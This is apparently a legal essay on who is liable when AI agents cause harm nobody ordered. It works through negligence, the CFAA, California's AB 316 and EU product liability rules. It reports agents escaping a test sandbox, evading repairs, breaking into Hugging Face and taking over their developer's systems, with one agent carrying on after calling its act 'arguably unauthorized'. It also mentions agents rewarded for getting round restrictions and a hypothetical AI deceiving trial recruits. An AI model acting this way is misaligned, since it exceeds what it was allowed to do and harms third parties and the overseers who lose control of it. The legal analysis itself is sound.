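*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes that the law rely less on intention. Where a rule requires intention, courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires proof that a person acted knowingly or recklessly, courts would instead judge whether the people who designed, maintained or used the program took reasonable care. Nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human worker with an agent. If the company would have been at fault for a technician's failure to follow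 up test 311, it should still be at fault if an agent read the gauge instead.

Ayres and Balkin justify this by arguing that the law requires proof of a state of mind partly to protect human liberty, since people may keep quiet if they can be taken to court for an honest mistake. An AI program has no liberty to protect and will not censor itself out of fear. However, the companies behind it may hold back a useful product for fear of being sued. The proposal would also be stricter on some users of AI than on people doing the same thing by hand. This difference seems easier to defend for industrial accidents than for speech, because a company that injures workers can already be liable for carelessness.

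### Following the choices back

Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, offers a way to look for the people behind a harm. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI* describes his 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which divides human choices into five layers:

1. the objective that the system should optimise;
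2. its training, including the data and feedback that shape its behaviour;
3. its deployment, including its permissions and safeguards;
4. the user's instructions;
5. continuing care, such as monitoring failures and responding to them.

At each layer, an investigator would ask whose decision was involved, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide responsibility. In the catalyst case, these questions would lead to the supplier that trained the model, the manager who set a target cost, and whoever let the agents dismiss readings without review. They would also keep the plant manager from taking all the blame merely for being last. Hilbert acknowledges that long supply chains, hidden evidence, later changes to a system and slow courts could get in the way.

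Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, doubt that investigators can always separate human contributions from machine ones. Suppose a user requests a report on the costs of reducing carbon emissions. As the agent reads, it shifts the report towards the ethics of adapting to climate change, and the user changes the next request in response. After several rounds, nobody may be able to tell which parts came from the user or the agent, a problem the paper calls "unmappability". Mukherjee and Chang recommend treating human and machine contributions as equivalent when allocating rights and responsibility. For accidents, they would replace the search for individual causes with strict liability or no-fault compensation, organised by company or by industry.

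This is a stronger objection to dividing up credit than to tracing harm. An investigator does not need to know who thought of the molecule to find out who set the range of test temperatures. Good logs would record many of these choices, and Mukherjee and Chang apply their rule only where reasonable record-keeping has failed to establish the origin. But some harmful features will emerge from a long exchange without any single choice causing them.

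In *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, an earlier version of their argument, Mukherjee and Chang (2025) claim that attribution would be clearer if AI had either no autonomy or complete autonomy. That may be true of credit for a creative work, but after an accident, concluding that the AI did everything would leave the victim with nobody to sue.

### When AI systems made the earlier choices

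Hilbert's method relies on a strong factual claim: "Every AI, without exception, starts with goals that a human defines". An article on AIhub argues similarly that when an agent deletes a company's live software, people defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its deployment. This fits reports from Anthropic and OpenAI that their senior people still approve major training runs and releases.

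It would fit less well after several generations of AI-built systems. Suppose engineers choose the objective, data and safeguards of system A, then let it build system B. B makes the same choices for C, and so on until E builds F, which runs the catalyst search. An investigator who follows Hilbert's layers finds that E chose F's objective and training data, another agent approved its deployment, a third wrote its instructions, and monitors built by D watched it. One generation back, the investigator finds more decisions by AI systems. Matthias foresaw an early form of this in software that writes other software through simulated evolution, where the programmer "creates a machine that programs itself".

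The chain ends with whoever allowed A to build B. People may also have made more recent choices, such as continuing to pay for the computers or not stopping the process when they could have. Hilbert's fifth layer covers such failures of continuing care. So as long as a company is running the systems, some human decision was almost always involved. But the people who made those decisions may have known almost nothing about F.

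They could still have known that something was likely to go wrong. If each handover has a 2% chance of introducing a serious flaw, and no later system repairs it, the chance of at least one flaw after ten handovers is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The 2% is only an illustration, and real chances would vary and be hard to measure. But as handovers accumulate, people can have more reason to expect some failure even as they lose the ability to predict any particular one.

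Gervais and Nay compare AI systems with animals, whose owners may have to pay for injuries even though nobody thinks the animal had a guilty mind. They say the two differ because an identifiable human principal's design choices shape an AI system's conduct. System F would be more like an animal in this respect, since its owner did not design it. The owner could still be liable, but Gervais and Nay would need another reason. Ayres and Balkin have one, because they would regulate people's choice to use AI as well as how they design it.

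### Is the decision to delegate enough?

Whether anyone is to blame depends on what the people who delegated knew and what else they could have done. Gervais and Nay focus on recklessness, which the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, defines as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An executive who learns that safeguards have weakened with each generation and lets the chain continue without trying to fix them could be reckless, even without having imagined a faulty catalyst. The same might be true of an executive who deliberately avoided running tests for fear of the results.

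But another executive might have commissioned good tests, limited what the agents could do and stopped the chain at every warning. If an unprecedented failure injured someone anyway, there might be nobody to blame. This can happen without AI too. Matthias describes a technician who loses a remotely controlled vehicle in a hole on Mars because of a sandstorm and a long radio delay, and nobody thinks the technician is at fault. An AI system's harmful act may look much more like wrongdoing than that accident does, which is probably why people find it harder to accept that nobody deserves blame.

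A reckless executive is to blame for taking a risk but did not intend what F did, and some offences require more than recklessness. Petrin (2026) finds that corporate liability can broadly adapt to AI, but considers rules that require heightened knowledge or intent vulnerable. Delegation may also be spread across several decisions. One team might hand over the choice of training data, another might hand over the safety tests a few months later, and a third might stop reading the reports. An investigator looking for one responsible person then faces the problem of many hands again.

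Compensation is easier, because a person or company can owe money without deserving blame. Matthias notes that in the Mars case, society can share the loss through taxes or insurance. If one company owned every system from A to F, a no-fault rule could make it pay for what F did even if no one knew which generation introduced the flaw. If several companies owned them, a court would have to divide the cost among them. Hilbert points to American law on hazardous waste cleanup, under which one company may have to pay the full cost when the harm is indivisible.

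Under a rule that requires proof of carelessness, the decision to delegate work to an AI system is not enough to establish liability. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil argues that fault would be difficult to prove even in that case, where the company was solvent and had identified itself. The victim would have to show what reasonable care involves in a field where developers cannot verify whether their own models are safe. Gervais and Nay would treat AI agents like employees, so that a company would be liable for their wrongs at work however carefully it supervised them, but Weil says the law does not currently allow this. McCabe reports in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* that courts have yet to test the existing law fully.

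Deterrence requires someone who can foresee the penalty and reduce the risk. Suppose F has a 1% chance of causing $100 million of harm. A company liable for all of it faces an expected cost of $1 million. A safeguard that halves the risk is worth $500,000 to the company, so it should buy one for $300,000. But if E designed the safeguard and nobody can tell whether it works, the company cannot compare the safeguard's value with its price.

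The company can still decide whether to let E build F, how many copies to run, and which decisions to keep for people. The threat of paying damages would give it a reason to choose cautiously, though a weaker one if rivals are moving faster by dropping human steps. An executive who approved the first handover may also have left, with a bonus for the faster research, years before F injures anyone.

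## Who is liable when an AI agent causes harm that nobody ordered?

When an AI agent causes harm that nobody ordered, the victim can usually sue the company that ran it, but will usually have to prove the company was careless. Anti-hacking laws are harder to use because they require intent, and courts have not decided whose intent counts when an agent breaks into a system on its own. Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product without proof of carelessness. It works well when an AI system designs something that a company then sells, but it does little for people harmed by an agent that a company runs only for its own use.

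The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of these rules. OpenAI accepts that its agents carried it out and has published a detailed account of what its staff knew beforehand, so most of the uncertainty is about the law.

### What people at OpenAI knew

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. To see what the models could do, it had loosened the safeguards it applies to public products. It meant the agents to work offline, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they reached the internet, and those struggling with their tasks looked for answers on other companies' systems. Most already had the correct answer but kept going because they wrongly believed the scoring software would also check how they had found it.

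The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. OpenAI's staff had several earlier chances to notice the problem.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Began leaving messages for one another and reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of this late in the month |
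| 27 June | Used their message board to move through OpenAI's network | On-call staff looked into an alert and decided not to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | The security team opened an incident, fixed the problems it knew about and later rebuilt the service |
| 8 July | Got back online and rebuilt the message board | Staff restarted the tests on the rebuilt service |
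| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nobody had yet connected the agents with the break-in |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | Staff investigated a new alert and traced the break-in to the agents |

Other companies had similar incidents. Cyprus Mail reports that Anthropic said its Claude models had breached three companies since April. Meta said one of its models had hacked another company after Irregular, which runs security tests for Meta, mistakenly gave it internet access. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* lists further intrusions by OpenAI's agents, including one into an Australian government website. Florida's attorney general alleges that the number of intrusions by OpenAI's agents had reached several dozen by 25 September, counting attempts on the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

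### Was OpenAI careless?

To win a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that OpenAI breached the duty, that the breach caused harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

Duty is probably the easiest of these. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) summarises the state's general rule, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care in managing their property or themselves. The rule applies to companies too, and it protects strangers as well as customers.

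Whether OpenAI breached the duty depends on what a reasonable company would have done. American judges sometimes use a formula from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in a case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant is careless if it fails to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent, or B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. A court would rarely have good figures for any of these, but the early warnings matter under the formula because each one should have raised OpenAI's estimate of P.

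OpenAI has conceded that, with hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of the early signals. Its investigation also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round restrictions. In OpenAI's favour, the security team repaired the flaws it knew about before the tests resumed. OpenAI also says that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. That would be a weak defence, because courts generally treat what employees learn at work as known to their employer, and a careful company makes sure that warnings reach the people who need them. The claimant's job is easier here than in the catalyst case, where no human had read the odd pressure reading, because people saw the warning signs.

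OpenAI could also argue that nobody yet knows what a careful AI company does, the problem Weil raised. But courts do not always wait for an industry to set its own standard. In a 1932 case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still found these owners at fault.

Causation depends on which decision the claimant calls careless. If it is the 27 June decision, OpenAI could reply that a pause would only have led to the repairs it made in July, which the agents got around almost at once. The claimant would do better to attack the decision to restart the tests in July, before anyone understood what the agents had been doing, because without the restart the break-in would probably not have happened.

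OpenAI might also blame Hugging Face and some of its users, because the agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems and used credentials that those users had left exposed on the internet. California reduces damages by the claimant's share of the fault, so if a court found Hugging Face 20% at fault for a $10 million loss, the company would recover $8 million.

The type of loss could also be an obstacle. Most of what the incident cost Hugging Face probably went on investigating, replacing credentials and repairing systems. American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, as California's Supreme Court did in 2019 when businesses sued over customers lost because of a gas leak. Hugging Face could reply that the agents interfered with its own servers and data, which is closer to property damage than to lost trade. A patient physically injured because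 an agent shut down a hospital's network would not face this obstacle.

A court may never answer these questions about Hugging Face, because its chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue.

### Surprise becomes harder to claim

Negligence covers only the kinds of harm that a reasonable company would have foreseen, so liability depends heavily on how broadly a court describes the harm.

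OpenAI could describe hundreds of isolated agents inventing a way to communicate, then using unknown security flaws to attack a company that had nothing to do with the test. Hardly anyone would have predicted that. A claimant would describe agents that were told to break into computers and broke into the wrong ones. The claimant's version seems closer to how courts usually think about accidents. Also, by July, OpenAI's staff had seen agents leave the test environment.

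The incidents at Anthropic and Meta make it harder for any company that runs such tests to claim it didn't know the risk. Legal experts told Cyprus Mail that more frequent break-ins would make it easier to argue that the next one was foreseeable. The effect will probably spread beyond AI laboratories, because a chemical company that gives agents internet access and a budget, for example, can now read about what agents elsewhere did with fewer resources.

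A careful company can still have a foreseeable accident. Car crashes are foreseeable, but drivers who take proper care are not liable for those they could not have avoided. Known incidents raise the standard of care, but a company that meets the higher standard still has a defence. The foreseeability test also loses its meaning if harm is described too generally, because anyone can foresee that a capable agent might do some sort of damage. If courts treated every failure to prevent such damage as careless, negligence would in effect become strict liability.

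Publishing an honest account of an accident can also help the people who sue over it. American evidence rules generally stop claimants from using later repairs as proof of earlier carelessness, but courts often do not extend this protection to a company's findings about what went wrong. OpenAI's report gives future claimants a list of missed warnings that they could otherwise obtain only through a lawsuit.

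### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue as a defense that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". This rule, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, was introduced as AB 316 and took effect in January 2026. It would cover both the chemical company in the catalyst case and the supplier of its model.

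Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that was not available, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant that had won with this argument.

The California rule still lets defendants present "evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability" and evidence that somebody else was at fault, and claimants must still prove every element of their case. OpenAI could not argue in a Californian court that its agents were to blame instead of OpenAI, but it could argue that no reasonable company would have expected agents to behave like this. Both arguments rely on the agents having acted on their own, and the permitted one gets stronger the more surprising their behaviour is.

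The rule probably blocks the superseding-cause defence that worried Scherer, because a company that blames what its system learned after release is in effect arguing that the AI caused the harm by itself. A defendant could still blame a later event outside the AI, such as a customer removing a safety limit.

### An AI agent is not an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer is responsible for its employees' wrongs even if it did nothing wrong itself. But an employee must have committed a legal wrong in the course of the job.

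An AI agent cannot meet the first condition. Only a legal person can be an employee or owe anyone a duty of care, so the agent has no duty to breach. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law from 2006, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, such as an estate agent. Despite its name, an AI agent is legally closer to a machine that the company owns.

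The difference can decide a case. Suppose OpenAI had employed a human security tester who, stuck on a difficult problem, broke into Hugging Face to find the answer. Hugging Face would have to prove that the tester did wrong and that the break-in was closely enough connected with the tester's job, but not that OpenAI's management was at fault. When an AI agent does the same thing, the claimant must prove a fault in how people trained, instructed or supervised the agent.

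A company is still vicariously liable for the staff who supervise its agents. If the staff who let the test continue on 27 June were careless, OpenAI is responsible for their carelessness. If OpenAI had left that decision to an AI monitor, the claimant would have to argue that relying on the monitor was careless, which is harder to prove if the monitor had done well in tests. A company can therefore reduce its vicarious liability by automating supervision. Gervais and Nay's proposal to treat agents like employees would remove this advantage.

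A company is generally not liable for the carelessness of an independent contractor, with exceptions such as especially dangerous work. If Meta is right that Irregular made the mistake, the victim may have to sue Irregular, or show that Meta was careless in choosing Irregular or checking its work.

### Whose intention counts?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal anti-hacking law in the United States. It allows criminal prosecutions, and it lets victims sue if they meet certain conditions, such as losses of at least $5,000. The central offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. In 1986, Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" to spare people who accessed someone else's files by mistake.

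A human who did what the agents did could face serious criminal charges. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then went back to looking for the solution. If a human hacker had written that, prosecutors could use it as strong evidence of intent. But an AI agent cannot commit a crime, and no established rule treats its reasoning as the intention of the company that runs it.

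A prosecutor would also struggle to base a case on the intentions of OpenAI's staff. They told the agents to exploit software inside a test, so they intended access to the test computers. Those who let the tests go on after the early warnings may have been careless, perhaps even reckless, but the CFAA requires more than recklessness. A prosecutor would need evidence that someone wanted the agents to enter other companies' systems, or at least knew that they were doing so. OpenAI's timeline suggests that nobody there knew about the break-in until a week after it. Ayres and Balkin's proposed presumption of intention would supply the missing intent, but courts have not adopted it.

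So conduct that can be a crime when a person does it may not be one when an agent does. The victim may still recover its losses by suing for negligence, but the state can no longer threaten prosecution.

### What *Amazon v. Perplexity* settles

The most important ruling so far on AI agents and the CFAA came in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can find and buy things for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, and the user's own browser communicates with the shop. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of Amazon's store before it sued in November 2025.

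The trial court sided with Amazon in March 2026, finding that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission regardless of what users had agreed to, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the order that had kept the assistant out of Amazon's store.

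The judges relied on the word "whoever" in the CFAA, which they took to mean a person. The law firm Shumaker quotes them describing the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They concluded that the user was the person who gained access, because the user's browser contacted Amazon and Perplexity's servers never did. The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that a broader reading could make criminals of ordinary people who use AI browsers.

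Hugging Face's situation is different because no user had sent the agents there, and they reached its servers from OpenAI's systems. If the agents were tools, they were OpenAI's, so it should be easier to say that OpenAI gained access. But it would be harder to prove intention, since a tool has no intentions that a court could attribute to its owner. At the hearing, one of the judges, John Hinderaker, asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a news report on Stockopedia. The ruling does not resolve this problem, and it leaves open how the CFAA applies to more autonomous agents. The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

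Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then amended its complaint to rely on contract law, and accused Perplexity of telling the appeal judges something contradicted by evidence from its own servers (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing in November, the trial judge suggested that a claim about what Perplexity's own employees had done might succeed (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Courts are used to judging employees' conduct. By 1 December the judge had dismissed some of Amazon's claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to continue.

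Contract law is likely to help Amazon more than Hugging Face. Amazon's customers accept its conditions of use when they open an account. OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials, and it is doubtful that this bound OpenAI to any terms.

### A lawsuit by someone other than the victim

Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI, but a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), did so in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. LASST argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

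LASST relies on two California laws. The state's computer-access law lets the owner of a computer sue an intruder. LASST did not own the computers, so it also needs the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a claimant who has lost money or property challenge a business practice that breaks another law. LASST cites as its loss the staff and resources it diverted to explaining the incident to regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

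In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted that a doctors' association could qualify in a similar way, by spending staff time responding to an insurer's policy. OpenAI will probably reply that LASST explains AI dangers to the public anyway.

The computer-access law also requires a state of mind, though knowledge is enough for its main offences. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). It also alleges that OpenAI switched off the filters that restrict harmful cyber activity and then failed to supervise the agents carefully (Business Today, *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*). The warnings of May and June support part of this, but OpenAI could have known that agents had escaped a test without knowing that they were inside Hugging Face. Even if LASST won completely, it would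 get no damages, because private claimants under the Unfair Competition Law can get only court orders and the return of money or property. LASST wants an order barring OpenAI's agents from other people's computers without permission.

### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is due to apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity.

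An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court judging this must consider the effects of any ability the product has to keep learning after release. Matthias thought that such learning excused the maker, but the Directive requires the maker to keep it safe.

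The claimant can also get help with evidence. Someone who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant records, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. The court may require the company to present them in an understandable form, so dumping millions of lines of agent logs on an injured worker would not be enough. A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these cases:

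- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage in question;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or reasonably foreseeable use.

A further presumption applies in very technical cases where proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

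But only human beings can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes are excluded. The two workers injured by the catalyst's fumes could claim, but Hugging Face could not because it is a company. Its users could not claim for files that an intruder had only copied.

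Companies in Hugging Face's position would have gained more from another proposal, the AI Liability Directive. It would have helped claimants prove negligence by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI did. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 but said in February 2025 that it would withdraw it because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's law therefore still governs negligence claims over AI.

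The Product Liability Directive also needs national legislation to put it into effect, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass. If a member state misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company. Judges would have to apply the older national law, interpreting it as far as they can to match the Directive.

### Is an agent that never leaves the company a product?

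In the United States, product liability generally applies to companies that sell or distribute products. OpenAI had not sold or released the research model that led the break-in, so a claimant would have to rely on negligence or some other law.

The EU Directive goes further. It counts a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer, and a product can enter service without anyone selling it. In an older precedent, from 2001, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a Danish hospital authority could be liable for a defective fluid that a hospital pharmacy had made for preparing donated kidneys. The fluid had ruined a kidney, and it made no difference that the hospital had never put the fluid on sale.

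An AI agent that a company builds to run its own factory would therefore probably count as a product, and a visitor it injured could claim compensation. OpenAI's research model is a less clear case. The Directive defines entering service as the first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, and a company could argue that testing a model is not using it, or that the use took place on American servers. Neither argument seems strong once agents are doing a company's everyday research in Europe, but a court could accept either for an early test.

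### A harmful product that AI designed

The catalyst is an easier case because it is a physical product with a manufacturer, so nobody has to identify its designer. Under the Directive, a manufacturer includes anyone who makes a product, has someone else design or make it, or sells it under their own name. The chemical company would be liable if the catalyst was less safe than people were entitled to expect, whether a chemist or a group of agents had chosen the formula. American courts also judge the design itself, often by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks. An expert witness can answer that without knowing who designed the catalyst.

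The supplier of the AI model is harder to hold liable. The Directive also makes manufacturers of defective components liable, but the model is not a component of the catalyst. The workers would have to argue that the model is itself a defective product and trace the gas that injured them back to its flaw, through eleven weeks of research and a manager's approval. Most claimants would probably sue the chemical company and leave it to recover the money from the model's supplier, if the contract between them allows that.

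The chemical company's most interesting defence under the Directive is that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect at any time from the product's release until it left the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that proves this escapes liability. Member states may keep or introduce stricter rules in some circumstances, and Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence altogether under the old law.

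The defence would fail for the catalyst as described. The compound broke down at a temperature the agents had never tested, and any competent laboratory could have heated it further. The company's ignorance would not matter, because the test is what anyone could have discovered.

Liability is harder to decide if AI systems know more than people do. In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom, the European Court of Justice held that manufacturers must keep up with the most advanced knowledge that was accessible at the time. Giuseppe Tesauro, the advocate general who advised the court, said it would be unrealistic to expect a European manufacturer to find an article that a researcher in Manchuria had published only in Chinese in a local journal. A language model can now read that journal in seconds, which makes far more knowledge accessible than in 1997.

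Suppose instead that a rival's AI system had found that this family of compounds is unstable, and the result was only in the rival's private files. The chemical company could not have obtained it, so the defence might succeed. If the company's own agents had made the discovery, the company would struggle to argue that the knowledge was inaccessible just because no employee had read the log. It might answer that a result in a log is not scientific knowledge until someone has checked it.

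Tesauro thought that even one isolated scientific opinion could put a manufacturer on notice, which would make that answer difficult. He was thinking of human scientists, who publish a limited number of warnings. A group of agents might list ten thousand possible hazards for one compound, nearly all of them wrong. If every one counted, the defence would disappear, because the company's files would always contain a warning that turned out to be right. Courts will probably need to ask whether the company had a reason to take a particular warning seriously, which brings back some of the judgment about reasonable conduct that product liability was supposed to avoid.

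A company may also have access to an AI system that would have found the defect if anyone had asked. The Directive asks whether the defect could be discovered, so a claimant can argue that an available AI tool made it discoverable. On that reading, the defence narrows as AI improves, even for small manufacturers that cannot afford the best systems. California takes a narrower view in cases about missing warnings. Its Supreme Court held in 1991 that manufacturers must warn of risks known or knowable from generally recognised and prevailing scientific knowledge. A risk that only an AI system had discovered, and no scientist had confirmed, would probably not qualify.

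## Would strict liability and compulsory insurance work better?

Strict liability would help victims of AI accidents because they could claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. It works only if the company can pay, which is the main reason for making companies buy insurance. Strict liability and compulsory insurance together would probably work better than negligence for accidents that a company and its insurers can afford. They would help much less with larger disasters, and insurers do not yet sell cover on the scale that the proposals require.

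### A claim without a careless decision

Under strict liability, the workers injured by the catalyst would have to show that the company's activity caused their injuries, but not what a careful company would have done about test 311. Similarly, Hugging Face would not have to choose which of OpenAI's decisions to call careless.

American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can cause serious harm however careful people are. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. He argues that courts should also treat creating powerful AI systems that nobody understands as abnormally dangerous.

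Weil's main complaint about negligence is that courts ask narrow questions. If someone driving an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or needed to make the trip at all. Similarly, a court would ask whether an AI company had run the usual tests, but probably not whether it should have trained the model. Under strict liability, the company must pay for the harm either way, so it has to consider for itself whether to train the model.

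Under strict liability, a company would also have to consider how many AI agents to run and for how long. It still controls those choices even if its staff no longer understand the safeguards, and it would have to pay for harm resulting from those choices even if nobody could prove that any of them was careless.

Weil's version would cover only foreseeable harms that arise from whatever makes the activity dangerous, so a company could still claim that an accident was unforeseeable. Few companies train frontier models, but running AI agents is becoming ordinary, and a court may hesitate to hold a chemical company that rents agents strictly liable, as it would the owner of a tiger. A legislature could remove that doubt by listing the activities it wants to cover.

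### When the loss is bigger than the company

A company is "judgment-proof" if it could owe more in damages than it has. In a hypothetical example, a project has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 billion loss, so the expected loss is $10 million. The company has only $2 billion in assets and cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $2 million. A $5 million precaution would remove the risk completely. Society would be better off if the company bought it, but the company would be spending $5 million to save $2 million, so it does not.

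In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which AI companies could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, while start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and thought Anthropic might survive by raising more money. OpenAI and Anthropic have both grown since, but a large enough disaster could bankrupt any of these companies.

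Weil proposes punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation for the victim's actual loss. Courts would impose them for near misses, accidents that caused limited harm but could easily have been catastrophic. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer severe side effects. The company would compensate the people harmed and also pay for the much larger risk it took by using a system that would deceive people.

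In the invented example, the company could not pay $8 billion of the possible loss, which is an expected $8 million. Suppose the project also has a 1% chance of causing a near miss. Punitive damages of $800 million per near miss would add 0.01 × $800 million, or $8 million, to the company's expected costs. The company would then face the full expected loss of $10 million and buy the precaution, assuming the precaution also prevents near misses. But if near misses were as rare as the disaster, the damages would have to be $8 billion, which is more than the company has.

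Weil makes the same point with ratios. If there are 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times the maximum insurable amount. If there are only ten, punitive damages probably cannot deter the most extreme risks. Nobody knows the ratio. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that AI systems give some warning. But a court would still have to estimate the size of a disaster that never happened, and defendants would contest every step.

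Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the large ones less likely. Weil acknowledges this danger in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and replies that punitive damages should depend heavily on whether reducing the particular harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. That is the right thing to measure, but it may be as hard to estimate as the risk itself.

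### Harm that nobody can trace

Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove fault, but they still have to prove causation. Suppose, in a second invented example, that a company's agents cause $10 million of harm in each accident, but victims can trace the harm to the company only one time in four. Ordinary damages would cost the company an average of $2.5 million per accident (0.25 × $10 million). To give the company the same incentive as perfect tracing, courts would have to award $40 million in each traced case, because 0.25 × $40 million is $10 million. If victims can trace a share *p* of the harm, damages must be 1/*p* times the loss.

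Multiplied damages exhaust a company's assets sooner. A company with $2 billion can pay four times the loss only for accidents that cost up to $500 million. Courts would also need to know how many accidents go untraced, and a company could raise that number by deleting its logs. Better tools for tracing agents would allow a smaller multiplier, and courts could presume that a company caused an accident if it failed to keep records.

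A windfall of four times the loss may seem unfair when other victims get nothing. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests paying part of any punitive damages into an AI safety fund, which would still deter the company without enriching one claimant.

Some harms are too diffuse for any multiplier to address. Weil accepts that nobody could sue over AI systems that spread misinformation or interfere in an election. A victim also could not sue a developer whose published research led a rival to rush out a dangerous product.

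### How nuclear operators are insured

Compulsory insurance is meant to ensure that a company can pay for the harm it causes. In the first invented example, an insurer that covered the whole $10 billion would charge at least $10 million. If the insurer could confirm that the company had bought the $5 million precaution, it could drop nearly all of that charge, so the company would save money by buying it. With only $2 billion of cover on top of its $2 billion in assets, the company would face expected costs of $4 million, less than the price of the precaution, and would still refuse it. Cover and assets together must exceed $5 billion before the precaution saves the company money.

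Insurance also creates moral hazard, because a company that can pass its losses to an insurer has less reason to prevent them. Insurers try to limit this by charging riskier customers more, making customers bear part of each loss, inspecting them, and refusing to cover those without certain safeguards. According to Trout, who works for an AI insurance start-up, these efforts can make companies safer overall, but only under the right conditions.

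He and others take as their model the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power. As the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains, reactor owners must accept all liability for nuclear damage to the public. After a severe release of radiation, they must also give up most of their legal defences. In return, the Act limits what the industry must pay for each accident.

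| Layer | Who pays | Maximum per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | A single pool of private insurers | $500 million |
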